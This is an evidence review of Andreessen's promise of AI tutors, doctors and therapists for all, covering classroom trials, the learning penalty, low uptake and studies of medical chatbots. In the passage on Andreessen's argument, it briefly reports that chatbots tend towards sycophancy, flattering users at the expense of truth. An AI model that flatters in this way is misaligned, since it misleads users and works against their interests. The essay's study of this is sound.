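# An AI tutor, doctor and therapist for everyone: Andreessen's promise, the evidence and the harms

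## What Andreessen promised and how the promise can be tested

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words, the American investor Marc Andreessen argues that artificial intelligence will improve almost everything people care about. The essay came out on 6 June 2023, about half a year after the chatbot ChatGPT. His predictions include a tireless AI tutor for every child and an AI adviser and therapist for every person. Two months later, colleagues at his firm added an AI doctor. Millions of people now use chatbots for tutoring, medical advice and therapy, and researchers have begun to test how well they work.

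Andreessen became known as a programmer when, as a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, an early web browser that became the foundation of the company Netscape. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. By 2026 he was advising the US President as a member of a council on science and technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington research institute CSIS.

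Andreessen gave his reasons for writing the essay a few weeks after publication, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, conducted by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. He said that a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels, and that the demands for regulation had gone so far that he could not let them pass. Most of the essay therefore argues against fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society or take all the jobs. The promises fill about a page near the beginning, and he gives little argument for any of them.

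### The wording

Andreessen first promises each child a tutor that will be "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful", stay at the child's side through every step of development, and help the child with "the machine version of infinite love". He then promises every person an "assistant/coach/mentor/trainer/advisor/therapist" with the same four qualities, "maximizing every person's outcomes". By September 2023 he was describing a constant AI companion for everyone, starting with children, which Fortune reporter Paige Hagy (2023) compared to the film *Her*.

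Andreessen's list mentions doctors only as people who will get an AI assistant, alongside scientists, artists and caregivers, and does not promise every patient an AI doctor. Two of his colleagues, Wolf and Pande (2023), made that promise in *Where Will AI Have the Biggest Impact?*, writing that "every single person will have a world-class AI doctor in their pocket". Andreessen went further himself in 2026, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI gives him better answers than almost any expert 99% of the time.

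Nearly all of this is prediction, but two sentences make claims about 2023, which are easier to check. Andreessen wrote that talking to "an empathetic AI friend" improves people's ability to handle adversity, and that medical chatbots "are already more empathetic than their human counterparts". He linked the first claim to a story from the US broadcaster NPR, whose headline mentioned both the promise and the challenges of therapy by chatbot, and the second to a USA Today report about chatbots answering patients' questions. He then concluded that patient and sympathetic AI will make the world "warmer and nicer", which is a broad claim to rest on two news stories.

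### The argument, and where it breaks

Behind the list stands a general argument. Put in steps, it runs like this:

1. More intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, including study, work, income, health and longevity. Andreessen calls this the best-validated conclusion in social science.
2. Human intelligence also built science, medicine and the rest of civilisation, and so raised living standards enormously.
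3. AI supplies more intelligence. It does so without fatigue or impatience and, as Wolf and Pande stress for medicine, at far lower cost than human labour.
4. Everyone's outcomes will therefore improve.

In the Stratechery interview Andreessen compressed the third step into an image: AI will give humanity a "forklift upgrade" and "effectively make everybody smarter".

Andreessen's argument is weakest where it moves from research on intelligence to the upgrade he promises. The studies compare people who differ in their own intelligence. They do not measure the value of getting good answers from a clever program, which is different from becoming cleverer. *AI will never substitute teachers. This failed experiment shows why*, a 2024 reply to the tutor promise in Fast Company Middle East, applies this point to schooling. It argues that learning requires effort from the learner, so a tool that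 takes over the effort also prevents the learning. The objection applies most strongly to the tutor, because a patient can benefit from a correct diagnosis without learning any medicine, provided he describes his symptoms well enough to get it and then acts on it.

The critic Paris Marx criticized the same step in Andreessen's argument in "AI won't save the world", a 2023 reply in the newsletter Disconnect. Marx complained that Andreessen had conflated human intelligence with a technology that is not intelligent, and that he had not hinted at any downside. The complaint about downsides is fair. The objection to the word "intelligent" seems to matter much less here, since a correct diagnosis helps the patient whatever one calls the system that produced it.

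Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, made a different criticism. He accused Andreessen of a bait and switch for calling AI "a computer program like any other", with no wants or goals, when he wants to calm fears, but crediting it with compassion, patience and even a kind of love when he wants to promote it. Andreessen could answer that the warm words describe how the output reads and don't imply an inner life. That answer works for patience, because a program that never tires will explain fractions as calmly the fortieth time as the first. It works less well for compassion, because a compassionate teacher or therapist sometimes says what the other person does not want to hear, and a tireless program won't necessarily do that. Andreessen himself said in the Stratechery interview that AI "has what we design into it", and companies design chatbots that people like to use.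 Such chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected within a week even to Andreessen's assurance that people control what they build. In "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", he replied that nobody completely controls a system merely by having built it, and that a programmer of Andreessen's experience should know this. Other early reactions contained less argument. Carrigan (2024), in *Marc Andreessen’s vision of the digital daemon*, reproduced the whole list of promises and commented only in the title.

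*AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, an essay from the teaching centre at Western University in Canada, argues that even an AI tutor without technical flaws would change the human relationship on which learning depends. But it also acknowledges that a student too embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a judgmental teacher may do better with a machine. People who hesitate to tell a doctor or therapist something shameful are in a similar position, so the absence of a human could count for or against Andreessen's promise, depending on who is asking and about what.

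### Money and motive

Marx also pointed out that Andreessen has a financial interest in optimism about AI, because it raises the value of AI companies whether or not they deliver, and his firm, a16z, invests in them. The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen says ChatGPT beats 99% of doctors. The evidence says no* (2026) lists a16z's stakes in the health-AI companies Hippocratic AI, Ambience Healthcare and Abridge. Johnston's *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026), a hostile survey of the firm's portfolio for the watchdog group The Midas Project, adds AI companion apps.

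Andreessen's financial stake in AI does not show that a tutor fails to teach or that a chatbot fails to comfort. He calls many of AI's critics "Bootleggers", meaning people who profit from restrictions, but concedes that impugning their motives is not enough and that their arguments should be considered on their merits. His own arguments deserve the same treatment. His stake is still a good reason to want evidence from people who do not share it, and to check who paid for a study and who chose what it measured. The objections about effort, sycophancy and missing evidence do not depend on his investments.

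### Four questions

Andreessen asks those who fear AI catastrophe, "What is the testable hypothesis?" We can reasonably ask the same of his own promises. Nobody can test for infinite patience or infinite love, and "maximizing every person's outcomes" is almost as hard to test because nobody knows what a person's maximum would have been. But the promises imply plainer claims that researchers can test. In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen endorsed the way engineers build a thing, test it, and work out its pros and cons. The same four questions cover most of what matters for the tutor, the doctor and the therapist.

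- **Is the AI's output good?** Experts can grade explanations, diagnoses or replies without a single pupil or patient ever using them.
- **Do people use it?** A tutor that children open twice and then forget teaches them nothing, however good its explanations are. The usual word for this is uptake.
- **Do people end up better off than under a stated comparison condition?** The comparison condition is whatever the people without the AI got: nothing, a place on a waiting list, a web search, ordinary lessons, or a human professional.
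- **Whom does it harm?** A tool can help most of its users and badly hurt a few.

A good result on one question does not settle the others. The essay's claim about empathetic medical chatbots concerns only their output, not whether people who read the kind answers got well sooner. Critics can make the same sort of mistake. Fast Company Middle East's example of a failed experiment is Ed, a chatbot that a company named AllHere built for the half million pupils of the Los Angeles public schools. In June 2024 AllHere furloughed much of its staff and the service stopped. This is a reason for caution about buying from start-ups, but it is poor evidence about learning, because the article reports no test scores from Ed's users or anyone else.

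### "Better than nothing"

Optimists' best reply, which covers all three cases, is that most people who would turn to an AI tutor or therapist have no human one. In medicine, Wolf and Pande argue that there are too few good doctors, that patients wait months, and that care costs more than many can pay. In education, Salman Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, predicts an affordable personal tutor for every student, and Bailey endorses the prediction in *AI Tutors*, a forum on Khan's book. On this view, it is a mistake to compare a chatbot with an excellent human professional, because a tutor half as good as a human one would be a large gain for a child who has none.

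For a great many people, the reply is right about what AI should be compared with, and a critic who compares chatbots only with experts has not answered it. But its strength varies from case to case. People often have some other source of help, such as a textbook, a search engine, a sensible relative or an appointment in three weeks. Some of the people with the least help can't get the AI either. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* points out that a third of humanity is offline. Schools and health services may also use a cheap substitute as a reason to offer less human help, which would change the alternative that AI's defenders want to measure it against.

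A tool can also be worse than nothing. Many complaints clear up by themselves, and a person who does nothing receives no false reassurance, while a tool may talk someone out of going to hospital. Even if AI is better than no therapist, that is a much weaker claim than Andreessen's, though it could be important for hundreds of millions of people.

### How to read the trials

Comparing pupils who use an AI tutor with pupils who do not would be misleading, because those who seek one out may already be keener or further behind, and either difference would affect their marks. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool by chance. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in everything, including traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them is evidence of the tool's effect. That effect is always relative to what the comparison group received, so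 a chatbot that helps more than being on a waiting list may still help less than a workbook.

Not everyone who gets a tool uses it. Researchers could drop the people who never logged in, but those who persist are rarely typical, and dropping the rest would bring back the bias that chance had removed. The usual practice is to count everybody in the group to which chance assigned them. The result is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered the tool. If the offer does nothing for people who ignore it, then:

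intention-to-treat effect = share who use the tool × average effect on those who use it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five pupils offered a tutor uses it, and that those pupils gain 0.3 units. The average effect of offering the tutor is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 units. A company may advertise the 0.3, but a school district deciding whether to buy the tutor for everybody should expect something nearer 0.06, unless it can get more pupils to use it.

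The units are usually standard deviations (SD), the ordinary measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different tests:

d = (average with the AI − average in the comparison condition) ÷ standard deviation

This d is the effect size. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a gain of d moves the median pupil from the 50th percentile to percentile Φ(d), the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point d standard deviations above its average. A gain of 0.1 SD takes that pupil to about the 54th percentile, and a gain of 2.0 SD to about the 98th. Andreessen had the 2.0 SD gain in mind when he appealed to a famous result on human tutoring in *Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn’t even started yet* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky.

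The average effect of human tutoring falls between those two figures and is a useful yardstick. In a 2026 synthesis cited by the newsletter Edtech Insiders, the education researchers Susanna Loeb and Carly Robinson report that human tutoring raises achievement by 0.29 to 0.37 SD on average. That would move the median pupil to somewhere between the 61st and 64th percentile, and it makes human tutoring one of the more effective things a school can do. An AI tutor with an effect of 0.1 SD would fall well short of that, but at a few dollars a child it might still be the better purchase.

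Averages are much less useful for detecting harm. A trial can find a sizeable average gain even if a few participants get worse, and most trials are too small to catch rare injuries. If researchers follow n people and see no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For a trial of 300 people, that is one in 100. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that more than 40 million people ask it about their health every day. If one in 10,000 of them were harmed, that would be more than 4,000 people a day, and a trial of 300 would almost certainly miss the problem. Evidence about rare harms has to come mostly from case reports, company data and court files, which seldom show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

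## The AI tutor: what trials in schools and universities found

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or two "sigmas". Schools could not afford a tutor for every child, so he challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well. Andreessen has cited Bloom's figure, as did Salman Khan in a 2023 talk, "The Two Sigma Solution", which promoted Khanmigo, Khan Academy's new AI tutor. Researchers have since run large trials of AI tutors. The results range from a solid gain to a loss, and none comes near two sigmas.

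### Where the two sigmas came from

Bloom's evidence came almost entirely from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, a professor at the University of Texas, re-examined their dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024). Anania and Burke randomly assigned children in grades 4, 5 and 8 to ordinary class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", in which a teacher taught the whole class but also quizzed the children, corrected their mistakes and quizzed them again. After three weeks, the tutored children outscored the ordinary classes by about two standard deviations. Von Hippel was more impressed by these small experiments than he had expected to be, and he accepts that the effect was real, but he disputes that tutoring alone produced it.

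The tutored children also took the extra quizzes. Anyone who scored below 80% (in Anania's study) or 90% (in Burke's) got corrections and a second quiz, which added about an hour of teaching a week. The mastery-learning classes, which had the quizzes but no tutors, gained about 1.1 SD. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD for tutoring, and even this figure depends on unusually narrow tests. Anania and Burke taught probability and map-making because the children knew nothing about either, and then tested only what they had taught. A 1982 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests like these and 0.27 SD on broad standardised ones.

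Nobody has replicated the two-sigma result. A 2020 meta-analysis of 96 tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, and none of the studies reached two. Von Hippel concludes that an intense, well-designed human tutoring programme typically produces a gain of about a third of a standard deviation, and that an AI tutor would be a triumph if it did the same cheaply and on a large scale.

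### Three large trials

Possibly the longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools ran from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied pupils who were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy exercises, where pupils could click once to open Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and does not give answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included at least some use of other mathematics software without an AI tutor.

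Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others. The difference was close to zero in the first year and about 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. The statistical evidence for the two-year average is only moderately strong. The researchers also registered the state's own test as a main outcome, but its results are still to come. Those results matter because Khan Academy chooses each pupil's exercises using scores from the test reported here, so the practice may suit that test unusually well.

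Khanmigo probably contributed little to the gains. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it could not test this directly, but the gain per hour of practice was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Pupils also made limited use of Khanmigo, according to message logs from the second year. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk". The programme could still be good value, because it costs about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

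Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger gain in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, they randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and seldom gives solutions. These classes used it for eight weeks, in two of their four weekly mathematics periods. The teacher introduced the topic and wrote starter prompts, the students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher led a discussion of what they had learned. The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 SD more than the others, but the 95% interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be trivial or larger than that of most human tutoring.

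Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution. But it published its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini. A bigger concern is that the result is fragile. The main estimate covers the 1,423 students who sat both tests and adjusts for their starting scores. Without the adjustment, the gain is 0.216 SD and no longer statistically significant, although adjusting seems reasonable because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind. The whole gain also came from grade 8, which improved by about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, so this could partly be luck.

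Stronger students gained more. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges that new classroom technology often widens such gaps and says it wants to narrow them. Andreessen promised every child a tutor, but the children who most needed help gained little from this one.

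At the University of Maryland, students with access to an AI tutor got lower grades. The university had developed the assistant and was considering it for all 40,000 students, but the provost wanted a study first (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, for *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew on materials the instructor had selected. Among sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower for students with access. In the full sample, which also includes comparisons between different but similar courses, the loss was 0.27 standard deviations and less certain. The loss seems to have been largest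 for students who were the first in their families to attend university.

Students with the assistant also did much less of their online coursework, with recorded participation in discussions, assignments and quizzes falling by 0.90 SD. Those who used the tutor were more likely to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced activities that had been helping students learn. That is plausible, but with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in the AI group could have lowered the average grade. The fall in participation, which was about as large in the full sample, is firmer evidence than the exact size of the fall in grades.

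The table converts the three results to percentiles, on the assumption that scores and grades follow a normal distribution.

| Trial | Comparison condition | Who decided when to use the AI | Effect | The median student moves from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Mostly the pupil | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | 52nd to 53rd |
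| Google, Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | The teacher | +0.26 SD | 60th |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | The same or a similar course without the tutor | Mostly the student | −0.37 SD (same course), −0.27 SD (full sample) | 36th (same course), 39th (full sample) |

The comparison conditions explain part of the difference. Sierra Leone has too few qualified teachers, so an AI that explains the material may add a lot there. Most of the comparison pupils in Tennessee already had practice software, and the Maryland students had a working course from which the tutor could distract them. How people used the AI probably matters at least as much. Teachers in Sierra Leone built it into the lesson, and 69% of students completed the full 12 hours that Google had asked for. In Tennessee and Maryland, students decided whether to ask for help. But the trials also differ in country, age, subject and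 model, and Google's trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the shared devices, the pair work and the structured lessons. Three trials are too few to establish which of these differences explain the results.

### The learning penalty

Students can do better work with AI while learning less. Researchers call it a learning penalty when people who practised with AI later do worse on their own than people who practised without AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this early, in a 2025 paper on high-school mathematics in Turkey. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. This is probably because students learn by working through problems, and the chatbot had done some of that work for them.

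Bastani's team also tested a version of GPT-4 that withheld answers and gave hints based on guidance from teachers. Students who used it avoided the penalty. Khan Academy designed Khanmigo on the same principle. Avoiding harm is a more modest achievement than improving learning, though, and withholding answers has a drawback. In the Tennessee logs, some pupils gave up on the tutor when it did not give them the answer they wanted.

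The Maryland students seem to have earned lower grades because they participated less in the course. This is probably a different problem from a learning penalty, where we would expect students to do better on homework and then worse on exams, because the Maryland students' homework did not improve.

The best overview of the evidence is a review that Stanford's AI Hub for Education published in November 2026. The hub had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, but Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted only 52 with strong evidence about cause and effect. Forty-two of those are about students' own use of AI. They found that AI seems to help learning more often when students use it to study than when they use it to complete assignments, but neither use helps consistently. Students often enjoy learning more with AI, even when they learn no more than they would without it. No study yet shows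 whether any gains last beyond the short term.

One study in the review shows how the penalty can arise outside an experiment. On an American mathematics platform, some problems consisted of text that students could easily paste into ChatGPT, while others relied on graphs and were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. In supervised tests, where cheating was harder, they then did relatively worse on the text problems.

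Newer studies make it doubtful that withholding answers reliably helps students learn. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. Two other American studies found that college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI, and in one study the advantage remained a week later. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may matter more than whether the tool is a special tutor or a general chatbot. They also note that the college students may have used chatbots to understand the material, while the Turkish pupils used theirs to get answers, but no study has tested this explanation directly.

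Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, summarised the review by writing that most AI tools don't help students learn. That is a little harsher than the review, which lists some short-term gains alongside the studies that found none. Some other summaries overstate the benefits by much more. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All had positive results, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Large average gains reported in such meta-analyses deserve little weight.

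### The five-percent problem

Educational software has long had low uptake. In 2024 the education writer Laurence Holt called this the "five-percent problem": companies often report impressive gains among pupils who use a program as recommended, but only about 5% of pupils do. Even if the program caused all of their gain, an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations among those 5% would raise the average across all pupils by only 0.015 standard deviations.

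Low use remains a problem with AI tutors. In a study of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts, pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Carly Robinson, who led the research, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that the result does not necessarily mean that AI tutoring fails, because pupils never came close to using the tutor enough to test it.

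Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor, did somewhat better in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Barshay reports that half of 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two problems a week, and that these pupils scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used the site less or not at all. Use was not randomly assigned, so keener pupils may have practised more. Only 6% used the site for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

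Khan has revised his expectations. In 2023 he said that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". By spring 2026 he was saying of Khanmigo that "for a lot of students, it was a non-event", in an interview that appeared in the Star-Telegram's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to come over, which some will do but most won't. His chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, added that students are not good at asking questions.

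Many readers took this as an admission of defeat. Khan replied in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had never said AI tutoring had failed. He had meant that the first version did not change learning as much as he and others had hoped. He added that Khanmigo did probe the reasoning of students who engaged with it, as he had intended. In the new version, Khanmigo is part of the exercises and asks pupils to explain their answers, so they no longer have to realise they need help and ask for it.

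When the Tennessee results came out, Khan argued in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the number to look at was 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full second year of participation, which would take the median pupil to about the 56th percentile. He has a point, because pupils left the remedial sessions once they caught up, and the lower figures count them even after they had left. But Oreopoulos and Low calculated the 0.14 SD by dividing the effect of being assigned to the programme by the share of time that pupils spent in it, about three-fifths. Khan wrongly suggests that it directly compares the pupils who stayed. If pupils who left kept some of the benefit, 0.14 SD is too high. Like the lower figures, it also measures the combined effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo, so it is weak evidence of what AI adds.

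### Would better models and better design fix this?

Optimists can fairly reply that these trials tested old technology. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026. Khanmigo made mathematical mistakes early on, communicated with pupils only through text, and could not watch them work. Khan says the models are now far better at mathematics but are only starting to handle drawings and diagrams outside demonstrations. Better models should reduce these problems.

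But earlier models could already teach when someone made sure students used them. Oreopoulos and Low cite a Harvard experiment in which an AI tutor built for one physics course roughly doubled what students learned in a lesson, compared with a well-taught class, and a trial in Ghana in which pupils who used an AI mathematics tutor over WhatsApp in two school sessions a week gained about 0.36 SD. The Harvard students were tested straight after the lesson, and students in both trials had set times to use the tutor, so neither result shows what happens when a school only makes one available. The results do suggest that the quality of the model was not the main obstacle in Tennessee, and the infinite patience Andreessen promised does not help pupils who never ask the tutor a question.

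Design might help with that, but small changes may not be enough. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by itself soon after the page loaded. The researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. In the study of the reading tutor, encouragement from human tutors got pupils to use it more but did not improve their reading. Changing the rules of the exercise looks more promising and does not require a better model. In another Tennessee experiment, which Walker and colleagues describe, an AI tutor produced a significant gain on practised material, but only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

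A better model could also make the learning penalty worse. The students who pasted text problems into ChatGPT still had to work through the graphs themselves, but current models can read graphs too. As chatbots become able to do more of the homework, learning depends more on the student wanting to learn or on a teacher noticing that the work is not the student's own.

The loss in Maryland has more to do with teaching than with technology. If students stopped taking part in discussions and quizzes because they had a tutor, a more capable tutor might draw even more of them away unless instructors made those activities harder to skip. Google draws a similar lesson from its success in Sierra Leone, calling the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's. Khan now describes AI as only part of the solution and calls investment in people the "biggest lever". He says that all of Khan Academy's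 partner districts will use the redesigned Khanmigo in the 2026–27 school year. A trial comparing the redesigned version with the same exercises without AI would show what the tutor adds, which the Tennessee trial could not.

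## The AI doctor: good answers and what patients do with them

Andreessen's "99% of the time" remark to Joe Rogan in June 2026 was about experts in general, but the New York Post turned it into a claim about doctors, as The Next Web reported. In July he made the medical claim himself and raised the number, writing on X that AI is "already a better doctor than 99.99% of human doctors", according to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Says AI Is 'Already a Better Doctor'* (2026).

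He offered no data for the 99%, though his July post did respond to some evidence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that physicians found fewer flaws in answers from the company's new model, GPT-5.6, than in answers written by physicians. The result is impressive, but like the study behind Andreessen's 2023 remark about empathetic chatbots, it concerns only the quality of written answers.

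### What ratings of written answers measure

The empathy remark comes from a study that John Ayers and colleagues published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2023. They gave ChatGPT 195 questions that people had posted on a public Reddit forum and physicians had answered there. Health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of their evaluations and rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the physicians'.

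The physicians were volunteers replying to strangers online, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. These doctors might have seemed warmer in a consulting room with a patient they knew. The people who asked the questions did not rate the answers, and nobody checked whether the advice helped them. The study supports the claim that ChatGPT wrote kinder forum posts than busy doctors did, but Andreessen's claim is much broader.

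OpenAI's comparisons were fairer to the doctors. In testing an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, the company gave physicians unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared the answers, 3,500 in all. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the panel rated the model's answers higher than the physicians' and found that they less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context. Fewer details are public about the GPT-5.6 comparison. A newsletter item reposted in *The Top AI models now outperform doctors and will soon be commoditized* describes it as blinded, with more than 20,000 ratings on a set of hard tasks.

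The newsletter AI-Rx objected to the GPT-5.5 result, arguing that such ratings probably measure communication more than clinical reasoning. This seems too dismissive, since the panel also judged accuracy and looked for missed warning signs. But the format does favour the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that OpenAI conceded about a similar comparison in 2025 that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers.

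Even a perfect result would not have justified Andreessen's figure of 99.99%. If GPT-5.6 had beaten all of the about 260 physicians in OpenAI's network, as many as 3 ÷ 260, or about 1%, of all doctors could still be better than the model. To support "99.99%", it would have to beat all of some 30,000 randomly chosen doctors. Samuels (2026) takes a more cautious view in *The Oracle Problem*, an essay in the newsletter of Andreessen's own firm, a16z, comparing medical AI to a student who has scored 100% on every test in medical school and is now going to treat you.

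High average ratings can also hide harmful answers. In a 2024 study described by The Next Web, doctors and GPT-4 answered 100 real patient questions. Patients found GPT-4's answers more empathetic and more useful than the doctors', but specialists flagged 15 of them as potentially harmful and warned that lay readers could not tell which ones.

Rachel Draelos and colleagues found something similar in a larger study, published in npj Digital Medicine in February 2026. Physicians reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask about primary care. They judged 21.6% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude to be problematic in some way, and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama. They considered about 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with about 13% for both Llama and GPT-4o. The versions tested are now old, and the study didn't include doctors' answers to the same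 questions, so we can't tell whether doctors would have done better. The gap between the chatbots suggests that "AI" is too broad a category for claims like Andreessen's.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how people use a chatbot's medical knowledge comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

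Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers), or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

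| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

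On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models chose the right level of care about as often as the controls but were worse at naming conditions. The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which implies that a little under half of them did so. The controls had no professional help either, only what anyone with an internet connection has, so this result counts against the argument that AI is better than nothing.

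The table shows two losses. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they saw the whole scenario, largely because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more later. Second, even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often failed to include it in their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of which were right, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

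A conversation can fail when the patient leaves out one detail. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can quickly kill, and the sudden start is an important clue. One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but not that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised lying down in a dark room.

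The participant had left out the most useful fact, that the headache started suddenly, but GPT-4o also made a mistake. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the symptoms in the message were enough to justify urgent help. A lay reader could not have known from the reply that it was wrong. When another participant sent a very similar message that mentioned the sudden start, GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care.

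The usual ways of testing medical AI would have missed these problems. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with chatbots playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their scores hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

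### Newer models and real patients

Rebecca Payne, the doctor who led the medical side of the trial, said in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". An optimist can object that the researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, with models that are now far behind, and that the participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients. People in real pain know where it hurts without remembering a written scenario, and they have more reason to ask follow-up questions. They may also be frightened or confused, so real illness could make the conversation better or worse. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that this will automatically help the people who use them.

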